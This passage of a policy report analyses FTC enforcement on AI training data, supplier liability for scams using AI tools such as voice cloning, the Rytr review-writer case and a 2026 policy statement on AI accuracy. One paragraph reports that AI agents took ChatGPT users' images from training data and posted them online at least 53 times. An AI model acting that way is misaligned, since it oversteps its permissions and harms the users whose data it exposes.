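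The FTC's authority over scraping is weaker than its authority over broken promises. A developer that copies the descriptions and photographs on the hotel's website has usually promised the hotel nothing. The FTC does not enforce copyright law, and courts decide whether such copying is fair use. In its October 2023 comment to the Copyright Office, the agency argued that training on creators' work without their consent might also violate Section 5, especially if it deceived consumers or reduced the work's value. Deception is easier to prove. If someone sells AI-generated songs as a singer's own recordings, the buyers have been misled, whatever the copyright status of the training data. If nobody has been misled, the FTC would have to show that the copying itself caused substantial injury or harmed competition. Such claims are largely untested, and none of the orders Khan cited concerned scraping.

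Strict limits on scraping could also help the companies Khan most wanted to restrain. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have large stores of data from their own products, much of which outsiders can't see or scrape. Meta has trained models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. A startup without millions of users has to scrape data, buy it or pay people to create it, so a ban on scraping would hurt the startup more than it would hurt these large companies.

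The rule against secretly changing old promises mostly restricts established companies, because they hold years of data that people gave them under earlier terms, while startups have made few such promises. Khan's principles on data therefore favor newcomers if the FTC enforces them mainly against broken promises, and incumbents if it concentrates on scraping. Khan did not discuss this tradeoff in the excerpt.

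### Training data after Khan

Under Ferguson, the FTC has continued to punish broken privacy promises but has demanded less from the companies that break them. In March 2026 it settled a case against the dating app OkCupid, its first privacy case under Section 5 since he became chair, according to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026). OkCupid had told users that it would share their information only in certain circumstances. The FTC alleged that OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data, to an outside company in which its founders had invested, and put no restrictions on how that company could use them. Inside Privacy identified the recipient as Clarifai, an AI company.

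The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars OkCupid and its affiliate for 20 years from misrepresenting their privacy practices. The companies did not admit the allegations and did not have to pay or delete anything. Clarifai was not a defendant, so the FTC could not have used this order to make it destroy a model. But the agency could have required OkCupid to ask Clarifai to delete the photos, much as it had required Rite Aid to direct other companies to delete images and algorithms.

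On the day of the settlement, Commissioner Meador called deleting data and algorithms "more extreme measures", though he said all options remained available. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that the FTC had also required no deletion in a $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney. These settlements suggest that companies have less reason to fear deletion than they did under Khan.

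*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the agency's greater interest in false claims about AI products. Workado, for example, said it had developed its detector of AI-written text using blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the underlying model was trained mainly on academic writing. The case concerned training data, but the alleged victims were customers who bought an inaccurate product. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House also told the FTC to review its old orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The agency has used that review to set aside an order against the writing tool Rytr, though that order did not involve training data.

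Khan's guidance has partly survived. The FTC deleted more than 300 posts in March 2025, most from her time as chair, Gizmodo reported. They included posts about privacy lawsuits against Amazon and Microsoft, according to Common Dreams. But the January 2024 post on model-as-a-service companies appears to have still been online in July 2026, and the FTC's blog archive still listed the February post in May 2026. Their survival could be an oversight, so the OkCupid case is better evidence that the FTC still accepts their main point, that a company must keep its privacy promises. Like Khan's staff, the agency also warned AI companies against burying important disclosures in their terms of service, in its proposed policy statement of July 2026.

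A larger test may come from OpenAI. In September 2026, the company disclosed that AI agents had taken ChatGPT users' images from its training data and posted them on other websites at least 53 times. OpenAI trains on what people send to the consumer versions of ChatGPT unless they opt out. Days later, the FTC was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic for unfair or deceptive practices and drafting formal demands for information (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*). It is not yet clear whether the agency will ask about training data. If OpenAI described the opt-out clearly, training on the images probably broke no promise. The FTC would then have a better case over how OpenAI protected the images, since users who let a company train on their photos have not agreed to let its agents publish them.

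## Who should answer for harm done with an AI tool

When a scammer clones someone's voice, the company that sells the cloning software, the developer of the underlying model and the cloud provider that runs it have all helped make the fraud possible. Khan's third principle, that liability should follow "capability and control", could apply to any of them, so the FTC needs a way to decide which of them to hold liable. In the excerpt, Khan offered two analogies from the agency's earlier work.

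### Robocalls and payment firms

In July 2023, the FTC and its partners announced a sweep against illegal robocalls. They targeted telemarketers and the companies that hire them, as well as lead generators, which collect and sell consumers' contact details, and the internet phone providers that carried the calls. Khan's other analogy was to cases against payment firms. The FTC had accused Walmart of letting scammers use its money transfers to take hundreds of millions of dollars from customers, and a payment processor of laundering credit card charges for tech-support scammers.

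A practical reason to hold suppliers responsible is that many scammers live abroad, beyond the reach of US courts, but buy services from American companies that the FTC can sue.

The analogies work fairly well for AI tools that a company hosts itself. A payment processor can see when an unusual number of customers dispute a merchant's charges, and can drop the merchant. A company that hosts voice-cloning software can likewise see what its customers upload and close their accounts. But a developer that releases a model for anyone to download can't see how people use it or take the copies back. Signs of fraud are also harder to recognize in a general-purpose model. A request for a firm but polite email about an unpaid bill looks the same whether it comes from an accountant or a scammer.

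Congress specifically authorized telemarketing rules against companies that assist or facilitate deception, but Section 5 has no such provision, as the FTC acknowledged in the Federal Register (2024). Unless an existing rule covers the fraud, the agency has to rely on "means and instrumentalities", the theory that a firm is directly liable for giving others the tools they use to deceive people.

The scope of that theory is disputed. In a 1999 case against Shell Oil, three commissioners described a company that passes on a false claim "with knowledge or reason to expect that consumers may possibly be deceived". That description fits a manufacturer that gives shops false labels, but it fits a voice-cloning company badly because the scammer supplies the lie. A federal appeals court used broader language in 1952, when it condemned anyone who gives another person "a means of consummating a fraud".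 The FTC also noted that it had brought some such cases without alleging knowledge, including one against CyberSpy Software in 2008.

### A sheriff's cloned voice

Suppose a company sells voice-cloning software for $20 a month, mostly to audiobook producers and people who are losing their voices to illness. A scammer uploads a recording of a county sheriff and uses the clone to call residents, telling them to pay a fine or be arrested. The scammer is breaking an FTC rule against impersonating government officials, which the agency adopted in 2024 and which covers cloned voices. Whether the software company is liable as well depends on what it knew and which standard applies:

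| What the company knew | Actual knowledge | "Knew or should have known" | Mere capacity for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that scammers can misuse any voice-cloning tool | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable |
| Its logs showed dozens of accounts cloning officials' voices, but nobody had read them | Probably not liable, unless staff deliberately avoided looking | Probably liable | Liable |
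| The sheriff's office had complained, and the company left the account open | Liable | Liable | Liable |

An actual-knowledge standard protects honest companies but gives them little reason to read their logs. If a company were liable merely because its tool could be misused, its liability would begin with the scammer's first call, before it could have responded. It would have to check that every customer had the right to use every voice, or stop selling the software.

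The middle standard is closest to Khan's principle, because it holds the company responsible for warning signs it could have acted on. But it leaves open how hard the company has to look for them. Lawyers often distinguish "reason to know", which means having facts that point to the fraud, from "should have known", which can include a duty to look for such facts. A company that kept no logs might escape liability under the first phrase but not the second.

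### The impersonation rule

The FTC's 2022 draft of its impersonation rule would have made suppliers liable for their customers' unlawful impersonation whether or not they knew about it. Most of the 22 comments on the question supported making suppliers liable, but many commenters worried about suppliers that didn't know what their customers were doing. The agency left the provision out of the final rule, and on March 1, 2024, it proposed a new version covering companies that provide goods or services "with knowledge or reason to know" that customers will use them for unlawful impersonation.

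The FTC maintained that supplying the means for such scams already violated Section 5, so a rule would mainly change the remedies. The agency could seek civil penalties for a first violation and go straight to federal court for refunds, which the Supreme Court had made much harder to get in *AMG*.

Khan defended the proposal with the example of a developer who "knew or should have known" that scammers would use its software, "designed to generate deepfakes of IRS officials", to deceive people about their taxes. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, pointed out that this hypothetical tool was built to deceive. Few people would defend its maker, but the example is little help in the case of the sheriff's voice, which the scammer cloned with a product that has many honest uses.

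TechFreedom argued that Section 230, the law that protects online services from liability for what their users post, bars such claims unless the developer materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Whether Section 230 covers generative AI is unsettled, and TechFreedom said the answer probably depends on how each system works. TechFreedom's argument is stronger for software that reads a scammer's script aloud than for a chatbot that writes the script.

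TechFreedom also wanted to limit liability to developers that know about the fraud or consciously avoid knowing, the standard in the FTC's telemarketing rule. It warned that a general duty to monitor users would be impossible for "all but the largest, best-financed companies to bear". This objection is awkward for Khan because her principle on bottlenecks was meant to protect small companies from large ones. It is less persuasive when a company ignores a complaint from the sheriff's office, because answering complaints costs much less than monitoring every user.

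Other critics, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, disputed the FTC's claim that the change would impose no compliance costs. Their objection was reasonable, because a company that can be penalized for what it had reason to know will probably pay someone to check.

The FTC dropped the provision while Khan was still chair, saying in a December 2024 notice that it had decided not to proceed with supplier liability "at this time" (Federal Register, 2024). The latest event in the timeline on Truth in Advertising's *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments* page is a January 2025 hearing, which dealt only with extending the rule to the impersonation of private individuals. Under the impersonation rule, the FTC can therefore penalize the scammer who clones the sheriff's voice, but it would have to pursue the software company under Section 5 or another rule.

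### The Rytr case

In September 2024, the FTC applied its theory to Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant with dozens of functions, such as "Email" and "Blogs". One of them, "Testimonial & Review", wrote customer reviews from keywords and a tone the user chose. The FTC accused Rytr of giving its users the means to deceive people and, separately, of unfairly offering a service "intended to quickly generate unlimited content for consumer reviews". Rytr settled, and the order banned it from selling any AI service that writes reviews or testimonials.

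The three Democratic commissioners, who outvoted the two Republicans, relied on reviews that FTC investigators had generated themselves and on records showing that some users had produced hundreds or thousands. The volume was their best evidence because hardly anyone could honestly review a thousand purchases, and Rytr arguably should have noticed that something was wrong. A tool that writes a whole review from a few keywords is also likely to invent details of an experience the user never had.

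But as Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* emphasized, the FTC did not allege that anyone had posted a fake review or that one had fooled a consumer. Commissioner Holyoak argued in her dissent that the alleged harm was speculative and did not meet the requirement of substantial injury. She also thought the majority had failed to weigh the benefits of the service, which could help people write truthful reviews of their purchases.

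In his dissent, Ferguson wrote that the FTC had applied the means and instrumentalities theory to products that were inherently deceptive or had no use except to break the law, such as mislabeled art and punchboards made for illegal lotteries. The agency had also applied it to suppliers of misleading marketing materials, as in pyramid schemes. Rytr's tool fit neither description, he argued, because people could also use it honestly. If potential misuse were enough for liability, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be liable too.

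The comparison with pencils goes a little too far, since Rytr had a function for writing testimonials. But the majority would have had trouble limiting its theory to Rytr. When Lekas asked ChatGPT for five fictional reviews of a blue jeans seller, it produced them almost immediately. A rule against review-writing functions would mostly lead companies to relabel them.

The dissenters were right about this case. The majority came close to punishing Rytr merely because its tool could be misused, even though the FTC had added a knowledge requirement to its impersonation proposal six months earlier. The FTC would have had a much stronger case if investigators had traced fake reviews on a shopping site back to Rytr and shown that the company knew about them.

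In December 2025, with Ferguson as chair, the FTC set the order aside. It found that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, according to Hinch Newman's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC “Means and Instrumentalities” Liability*. Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". The decision gives other companies a good argument against similar cases, but the FTC could still use the theory against the maker of Khan's imaginary IRS deepfake tool.

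### From misuse to misleading claims

Three months before the FTC set aside the Rytr order, Mufarrige (2025) said in *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025* that the agency's new priorities were to pursue people who use AI to commit fraud and companies that make false claims about AI products. For example, the FTC had sued Air AI, which said its software could replace human customer service representatives and earn business owners large sums.

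Under Ferguson, the FTC has kept pursuing payment firms that help scammers, as it did under Khan, but it has rejected her extension of that approach to AI tools with honest uses. Mufarrige cited a June 2025 settlement in which the payment company Paddle agreed to pay $5 million over allegations that it had facilitated deceptive tech-support schemes.

Mufarrige said the FTC would no longer engage in "backdoor-legislating through settlement, blog post, or policy statement". Less than ten months later, the FTC proposed a policy statement that President Trump had ordered in December 2025. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish it for comment.

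The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim to give the best answers they can. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue another objective may therefore be deceiving its customers. One of the FTC's examples is a model trained to distort factual answers to correct what its developer considers "historical injustices". Ordinary mistakes, known as hallucinations, do not count as deception, though misleading customers about how often they happen might. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its objectives prominently enough to change what customers expect.

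Khan wanted to hold suppliers responsible for helping other people break the law, while this proposal concerns what a company leads its own customers to believe. The proposal would not make the voice-cloning company liable for the scammer's calls. The FTC could act if the company falsely promised to check that every speaker had consented, but the agency could already do that without a new policy.

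Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* argues that the legal analysis covers only claims about AI models, not the statements that models produce. On that reading, the proposal is mostly ordinary deception law. A developer that advertises a neutral chatbot but secretly trains it to favor one party has misled its customers. The implied promise is the weaker part of the proposal, because a company that has said nothing about neutrality may not have promised it.

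Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), went further and asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argued that developers can't build a useful chatbot without choosing which answers to prefer, so there is no unaltered version for the FTC to use as a standard. They also compared the policy to making newspapers carry disclaimers whenever officials thought the papers had put ideology ahead of accuracy. They warned that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. This objection is strongest if the FTC judges the answers themselves, and much weaker if it acts only on specific promises that a company broke.

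### Companies that adapt someone else's model

Many companies that sell AI products did not build the model inside them. Suppose a tutoring company fine-tunes another developer's model to teach history and advertises "objective answers". If the developer had secretly trained the model to slant its account of the Civil War, the tutoring company might not know and might be unable to fix it. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that such a company could arguably face enforcement anyway.

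The tutoring company has some defense, because the FTC says it is concerned with intentional steering. But deception under Section 5 does not generally require intent, and the company made the claim about objectivity. Under Khan's principle, the FTC would focus on the developer, which had the most control over the slant. The tutoring company could probably best protect itself by promising less, or by getting written assurances from the developer about how it trained the model.

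### The claim to override state law

The FTC also argues in the proposal that Section 5 can override state AI laws that push companies to deceive their customers. Its main example is Colorado's AI law, which the state revised in May 2026. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC objects that the law can make AI companies liable for discrimination resulting from their customers' use of AI. Colorado's approach was therefore similar to Khan's recommendation to look upstream from a tool's user to its supplier. The FTC now worries that suppliers will respond by secretly altering their systems' answers.

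The FTC Act is a weak basis for a general argument against state AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* explains that the Act neither expressly overrides state law nor takes over the whole field of consumer protection. It could therefore override a state law only where the two conflict, such as when a state requires companies to deceive people. A developer that adjusts its hiring software to comply with Colorado's law can obey both laws by clearly telling employers about the adjustment. Arnold & Porter notes that the FTC might still argue that the state law is an obstacle to the purposes of federal law, since some adjustments are hard to disclose fully. A court would have to decide, because a policy statement could not settle the question by itself.

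Every state also has its own consumer protection laws, as Tech Policy Press points out. In a comment on the proposal, State Attorneys General (2026) agreed with the FTC that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements. A state could therefore sue a developer for false claims about its product even if the FTC did nothing.
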